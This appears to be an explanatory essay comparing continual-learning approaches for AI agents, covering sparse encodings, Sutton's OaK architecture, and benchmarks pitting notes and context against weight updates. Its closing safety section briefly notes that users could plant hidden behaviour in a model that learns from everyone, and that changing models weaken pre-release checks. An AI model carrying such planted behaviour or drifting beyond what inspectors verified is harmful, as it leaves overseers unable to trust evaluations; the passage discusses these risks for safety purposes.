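The one-hot agent collected 76% more reward than the dense agent in the wall maze and 53% more in the key-and-door maze. If anything, the comparison favored the dense agent, because the team had tuned the main learning settings for it and reused them for the others. Meyer and colleagues see a clear ranking of all the encodings in both mazes. The results support this for one-hot encoding, but the intervals for the sparse and dense agents overlap in the key-and-door maze.

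Meyer and colleagues think the code helps because it is sparse and binary, not because its variables take a limited set of values. To test this, they gave two world models the same information from the same autoencoder. One received it in one-hot form. The other received, for each variable, the list of decimal numbers the autoencoder had learned for the chosen value. Both codes were discrete, but the one-hot model was far more accurate. In a separate experiment with changing mazes, the team varied the sparsity while keeping the model's size constant. Agents did best with seven zeros for every 1, the same proportion as in the 32-number example. These experiments don't establish whether sparsity or binary values matter more. Having a separate weight for each value would explain why new learning disturbs old learning less, but the experiments did not isolate that mechanism.

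Minigrid, the software behind the mazes, builds its worlds out of discrete squares and objects, which may make a discrete code look better than it would elsewhere. Meyer and colleagues point out that DreamerV3, an agent built by other researchers, uses a similar code successfully in much richer settings such as the game Minecraft. That is good evidence that the encoding works in complex settings, but not that it keeps its advantage in adapting to change there.

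### Sutton's design for a whole agent

A complete agent needs more than an encoding and a way to test learning algorithms. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) laid out twelve steps towards one, and the eleventh is an architecture called OaK. In Sutton's summary of OaK, given in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), every component learns continually, and every weight has its own learned step size, which sets how far it moves in response to an error. The agent also keeps inventing abstractions. In the key-and-door maze, it might pick out holding the key as a useful feature and set itself the subtask of getting the key. It would then learn an option, which is a way of acting plus a rule for when to stop, and a model of what follows when that option ends. With such models it could plan "fetch the key, then open the door" in two steps instead of dozens of moves.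 It would also keep discarding features and subtasks that proved useless.

Meyer's work on encodings bears on perception, which Sutton and colleagues call perhaps the least well understood part of their agent, and interactivity offers a way to test the continual learning that every part needs. The most ambitious part, planning with a model built on abstractions that the agent discovers for itself, remains undemonstrated. Meyer's world models predicted one move at a time, learned from a fixed set of recorded moves, and never guided an agent's plans. Antonoglou and colleagues published a system in 2022 that learns a model and plans with it, and Meyer's world models borrow part of their method. Sutton therefore went too far when he told Sequoia Capital that the field has no instance of an agent doing this. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on self-discovered abstractions,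 which is fairer. In July 2026 Sutton and Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build OaK. Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, reports that it hopes one day to run an agent on 20 watts. Javed says that doing this with a trillion weights is impossible with current technology.

Neither Javed nor Sutton objects to pretraining itself. Javed is happy for developers to do as much of it as they like if the model keeps learning afterwards, and Sutton expects future robots to start as copies of experienced ones. But Javed doubts that anyone could simply switch an existing LLM to their methods. To prevent forgetting, these methods give most weights tiny step sizes, so that a new example changes only a few weights. The network has to learn those step sizes along with everything else, so Javed concludes that a new foundation model would have to train this way from scratch.

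## The case for pretrained models with memory and retraining

Javed thinks his methods require training a new foundation model from scratch. That is a lot of work if existing models can get the benefits of continual learning another way, as the big AI laboratories are betting they can.

### The laboratories' bet

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel sets out the AI laboratories' case before arguing against it. By his estimate, models in training are about a million times less efficient at learning than people. Optimists reply that a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. They care about how fast a model learns within a session, which has improved as companies have added reinforcement learning. A model that has practised on thousands of varied tasks has learned to recover from errors and try another approach when one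 fails. If those habits carry over to unfamiliar work, the model lacks only facts about the particular job, which its context can supply. New employees often need six months to become productive, so the optimists want a context that holds six months of work.

Some people who train models say they already see this carry-over. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said so in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a discussion that Patel hosted. When Patel asked what technical obstacle could keep AI from transforming the world by 2036, Millidge answered that the carry-over could fail while continual learning remained unsolved, though he thinks that unlikely.

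Patel is more doubtful, because this kind of training needs tasks that agents can attempt many times from the same starting point. Developers can copy a software project and set a thousand agents to work on it, but Amazon would block a thousand agents sent through the same checkout. Patel thinks this is one reason models have been slower to master ordinary websites and applications than programming. Developers can build replicas of websites, but they can't replay an election campaign or a court case. That is a good reason to expect uneven progress, but the bet could still succeed if skills transfer from the tasks developers can copy to the ones they can't. The optimists expect this to happen, and Patel agrees that it is an open question.

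### What contexts, notes and new releases supply

A long context keeps everything the model has read in a session. The model stores a set of numbers for each token to refer back to later. Patel calculates that this store grows by 320 kilobytes per token in Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, so a million tokens would take up about 320 gigabytes. The weights of the same model hold only about 0.075 bits for each token of its training text. The extra detail helps a model learn from a single example in its context, but storing it makes a context that grows for years impractical. An hour of video takes about a million tokens. When a context fills up, many systems have the model summarise it and continue from the summary, which loses whatever the summary leaves out.

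Notes let information outlast the session. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* makes the fullest case for them. Its scheme is "prosaic" in that it needs no theoretical breakthrough. After each task, the model writes a few short memories, which go into every later context, and longer documentation, which it looks up when needed. For the office assistant, a memory might be that the financial year starts in April, and the documentation might explain how each sales report is put together.

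The essay uses invented but reasonable numbers to illustrate this scheme's capacity. Suppose a context holds a million tokens and a task needs half of them. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each, the other half fills up in 50 days. If it writes only 1,000 tokens a day, that takes 500 days.

The hard part is choosing what to write. The model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy wouldn't, and the essay concedes that current models do this poorly. Some also bring up old notes when they are irrelevant. The essay sketches an untested way to train models directly in choosing what to write, by giving the notes to a new copy of the model and rewarding notes that help it on later tasks. Most of those tasks would resemble the original, but some would be unrelated, so that the model also learned when to ignore its notes.

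A new model inherits its predecessor's notes, compresses them and brings better general abilities. According to the essay, real gains in intelligence come only from such new releases. But the new model's weights don't automatically incorporate lessons from its predecessor's work. One reader of the essay suggests publishing documentation online so that it enters the next model's training data, but a company can hardly publish its customers' files. Patel considers this an enormous waste. He estimates that 30–50% of a laboratory's computing goes into running models for users, and that almost none of that work improves the models.

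The essay also argues that if releases came only an hour apart, the scheme would be functionally identical to continual learning. That is true only if each release learns from what the previous one did in use. If it does, much of the dispute is about how quickly the weights should be updated with what is learned in use, and whose use that should be.

### What frozen models can already do

Frozen models already do difficult intellectual work. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* notes that an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and models have since begun proving new results. In *Continual-ARC*, a benchmark paper, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (November 2026) report that Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of their code, then launched and monitored their experiments on remote machines.

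Another example comes from their experiments with ARC, a set of puzzles designed to test how efficiently a system picks up a new skill. Each puzzle gives a few examples of one grid of coloured squares being turned into another, and the solver has to infer the rule. GLM-5.3 Flash, a fairly small model, solved nearly all of 200 puzzles from the first and easiest edition, with up to eight attempts and eight examples for each.

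GLM's weights stayed fixed throughout, and Claude's don't change in use either. Many impressive results come from frozen models like these, but not all do. Cursor Tab, a tool that predicts a programmer's next edit, keeps training on more than 400 million requests a day, but it learns the same narrow task from everyone. Lenton and colleagues also note that the strongest systems on the first edition of ARC adjust their weights while solving a puzzle and then discard the changes.

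These results show that a system can do hard intellectual work without changing its weights as it works. They are weaker evidence against the claim that AGI requires continual learning, because a single proof or program doesn't test whether a system improves over months in the same job. In the *Continual-ARC* project, a person still kept notes on each design decision and the reason for it.

### Can notes and context replace changes to the weights?

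Patel replies that notes cannot replace practice, and illustrates this with a story about saxophone students who leave one another written advice. He adds that people get better at a job by compressing experience into intuitions, and that remembering every detail would get in the way. Several recent benchmarks can partly test this.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, gave frozen models series of related problems in six fields, including software engineering, disease forecasting and poker. In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with deliberately obscure labels. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores more for using fewer. An agent that remembers what the labels mean needs fewer queries, until a reorganisation halfway through makes some of its knowledge wrong. The team ran each system once with its accumulated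 experience and once starting fresh on every problem, then calculated:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 0.40 fresh and 0.55 with experience, where the maximum is 1, has a gain of 25%.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the context, had an average gain of 25.4%. With a notepad instead of the full history, the same model gained 18.2%. ACE, a system that maintains a written playbook, gained 8.6% and cost the most to run. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems, but the results varied by model. With GPT-5.4, the memory system Mem0 gained 20.2% and plain context 20.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with a notepad. The models often persisted in early mistakes even after feedback showed they were wrong. The benchmark shows that frozen models learn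 on the job, though far from fully. The team tested no system that changes its weights, so the benchmark can't show that doing so would work better.

Whether notes help also depends heavily on how much the tasks have in common. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, compared streams of tasks designed so that earlier solutions could be reused with ordinary streams in which they might not be. Wizwand's *Code Generation on CodeEval-Pro BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro and HumanEval-Pro (1st Pass)* lists the coding scores. An agent without memory averaged 44.8. With the team's memory design, MemProbe, the score rose to 66.7 on the reusable streams but was 43.1 on the ordinary ones, where none of the seven memory designs beat the agent without memory. A benchmark will therefore make notes look useless if its tasks overlap little, and more useful than they generally are if it is built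 around reuse.

Notes can also help with new tasks in a familiar field. In *MUSE* (2026), an agent for scientific programming solved 44.3% of 140 problems without memory and 62.1% with notes from a different benchmark. Notes from the target benchmark raised this only to 66.4%. The gain was smaller in *SkillGLoW* (2026), where a library of written skills raised the success rate on 30 unseen software repairs from 40.0% to 45.6%.

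*Continual-ARC* is the most direct test of notes against weights. Lenton and colleagues served 25 kinds of ARC puzzle in a stream of 200. Each kind came back eight times with a new grid, sometimes after a long gap. A wrong answer or a request for an example cost one point, and failing a puzzle cost 16. The team then froze each learner and gave it 100 new puzzles of the kinds it had met and 100 of kinds it had not. The scores are the share of the cost a learner saved compared with a version whose memory the team wiped before each puzzle, so 0 means that its experience was worth nothing:

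| Learner and what it kept | Familiar kinds | New kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, its own notes | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Qwen, saved examples | 0.37 | −0.01 |
| Qwen, saved programs | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Qwen, changes to its weights | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| GLM, notes with expert guidance | 0.74 | 0.07 |

The Qwen model here is Qwen3.5-9B, which has about 9 billion weights. On familiar puzzles, a library of short programs did at least as well as training the weights, so external storage works well for remembering solutions. On new kinds of puzzle, only training the weights gave a clear benefit. This supports Patel's distinction between notes and skill.

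The comparison is limited because Qwen was trained to imitate GLM, a stronger model that had expert guidance, and a leading model has no stronger model to imitate. Training without a teacher, including a version in which Qwen learned from itself, failed. Qwen also improved partly by learning to use the software around it. Before training, it solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles with that software and 31 in a simpler set-up. After training it solved about 50, so it had also learned something about the puzzles.

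Notes sometimes failed because of poor engineering. GLM wrote down a rule for every kind of puzzle, but the software displayed only six notes at a time and chose them before the next puzzle was known. It showed GLM the right rule on only 40 of 154 occasions. A better way of choosing notes would fix that, but this problem doesn't explain why even good notes and programs failed to help with new kinds of puzzle.

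*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) reports more mixed results from comparing eight methods on Qwen3-8B as the model moved from using software tools to finance questions and then biology. GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions, raised the finance score by almost 40 points, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. SDFT, which trains the weights while keeping the model close to its previous version, finished with all three scores at or above where they began. The comparison slightly understates what written instructions can do, because an engineer could save the finance version and reload it for finance questions.

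The ranking was different when the task was to learn facts that had recently changed on Wikipedia. GEPA learned the most new facts, though its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. So for a fact like the start of the financial year, a note is safer than changing the weights, because it leaves the rest of the model's knowledge alone.

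Sharing one set of weights among users is also much cheaper. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel explains that servers run a model efficiently only when thousands of sessions share the same weights. He estimates that giving one person a private version could make the computing more than 100 times less efficient. A large company could fill a server with its own traffic, so big organisations are likely to be the first to get weights that learn their own work.

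### Is pretraining a head start or a detour?

Patel objects to frozen models but not to pretraining. He thinks pretraining and reinforcement learning have produced agents just competent enough to start learning from real work. He imagines that by the end of 2027, an AI might work alongside someone for a week and get a thumbs up or down. If the week went well, training would transfer what the AI had learned to its weights.

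He describes one method for this, called on-policy self-distillation. It uses two copies of the model with the same weights, a teacher that has the whole week in its context and a student that doesn't. The student attempts a problem, and training adjusts its weights so that the probability it gives each token moves closer to the teacher's. Nobody has to mark the answer, and the student gets a training signal at every token instead of a single reward at the end. The method depends on the teacher's ability to learn well from its context, which today's models get from pretraining.

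The ARC results fit the idea that pretraining gives a model a head start. Qwen improved at new kinds of puzzle within 200 rounds, which seems very unlikely for a network that had to learn everything from the puzzles themselves. But the experiment didn't include such a network, so it didn't measure how much pretraining contributed.

The worry that pretraining is a detour makes more sense over the long run. Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the AI company Baseten, raised a version of it in the discussion Patel hosted, when he wondered how far today's recipe is from the best learner that could run on a chip. Springer and colleagues also found that long pretraining can make weights harder to change afterwards, which would matter far more to a model that had to keep learning for years. But a flawed start can be the quickest route to a system that helps researchers find a better one. The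 evidence so far favours building on pretrained models, but it does not show that the final design will look like them.

### Does AGI need learning on the job?

The disagreement about AGI is partly over the term "continual learning", which doesn't specify where a system stores what it learns. An agent with frozen weights that keeps improving through its notes could count. AGI quite plausibly requires learning on the job in this broad sense, since a worker who forgot every correction overnight would fail at many ordinary jobs. The claim that the learning must change the weights is stronger and has less support.

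*Prosaic Continual Learning* concludes that frequent releases are enough for general progress, and that documentation is enough for the details of a particular company. But it also concedes that jobs differ in what an agent has to remember. A programming agent may need only short memories, while one steering a robot through a factory may need a map and a description of every mistake it has made. Patel raises harder cases. He doubts, for example, that any training environment could make an AI as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson.

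If AGI must cover the full range of intellectual work, then one important job that can't be done with notes, context and new releases would show that AGI needs something more. Nobody has clearly identified such a job. The medical studies in *Continual Learning Bench* are a candidate, because no system there learned much from one study to the next, but a system that changed its weights might have failed too. Nobody has proven that notes will suffice for every job either. Most commercial uses don't depend on the answer, because an AI that could do only the jobs with good written records would still be enormously useful.

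### Safety when a model keeps changing

Learning in the weights would make a model harder to keep safe. In the 2025 keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan warns that many evaluation and alignment methods assume an unchanging model, including reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, which developers use to shape a model's behaviour before release. Patel points out that inspectors would learn much less from a pre-release check if the model changed every day, so he suggests monthly or quarterly inspections. He also worries that users could plant hidden behaviour in a model that learned from everyone. Freezing the weights reduces these risks but doesn't remove them. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent with frozen weights still changes as it summarises its history and revises its memory, so a test on its first day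 may not predict its later reliability. But a person can read and delete a bad note in the agent's memory, which is far harder to do with a bad lesson spread across billions of weights.
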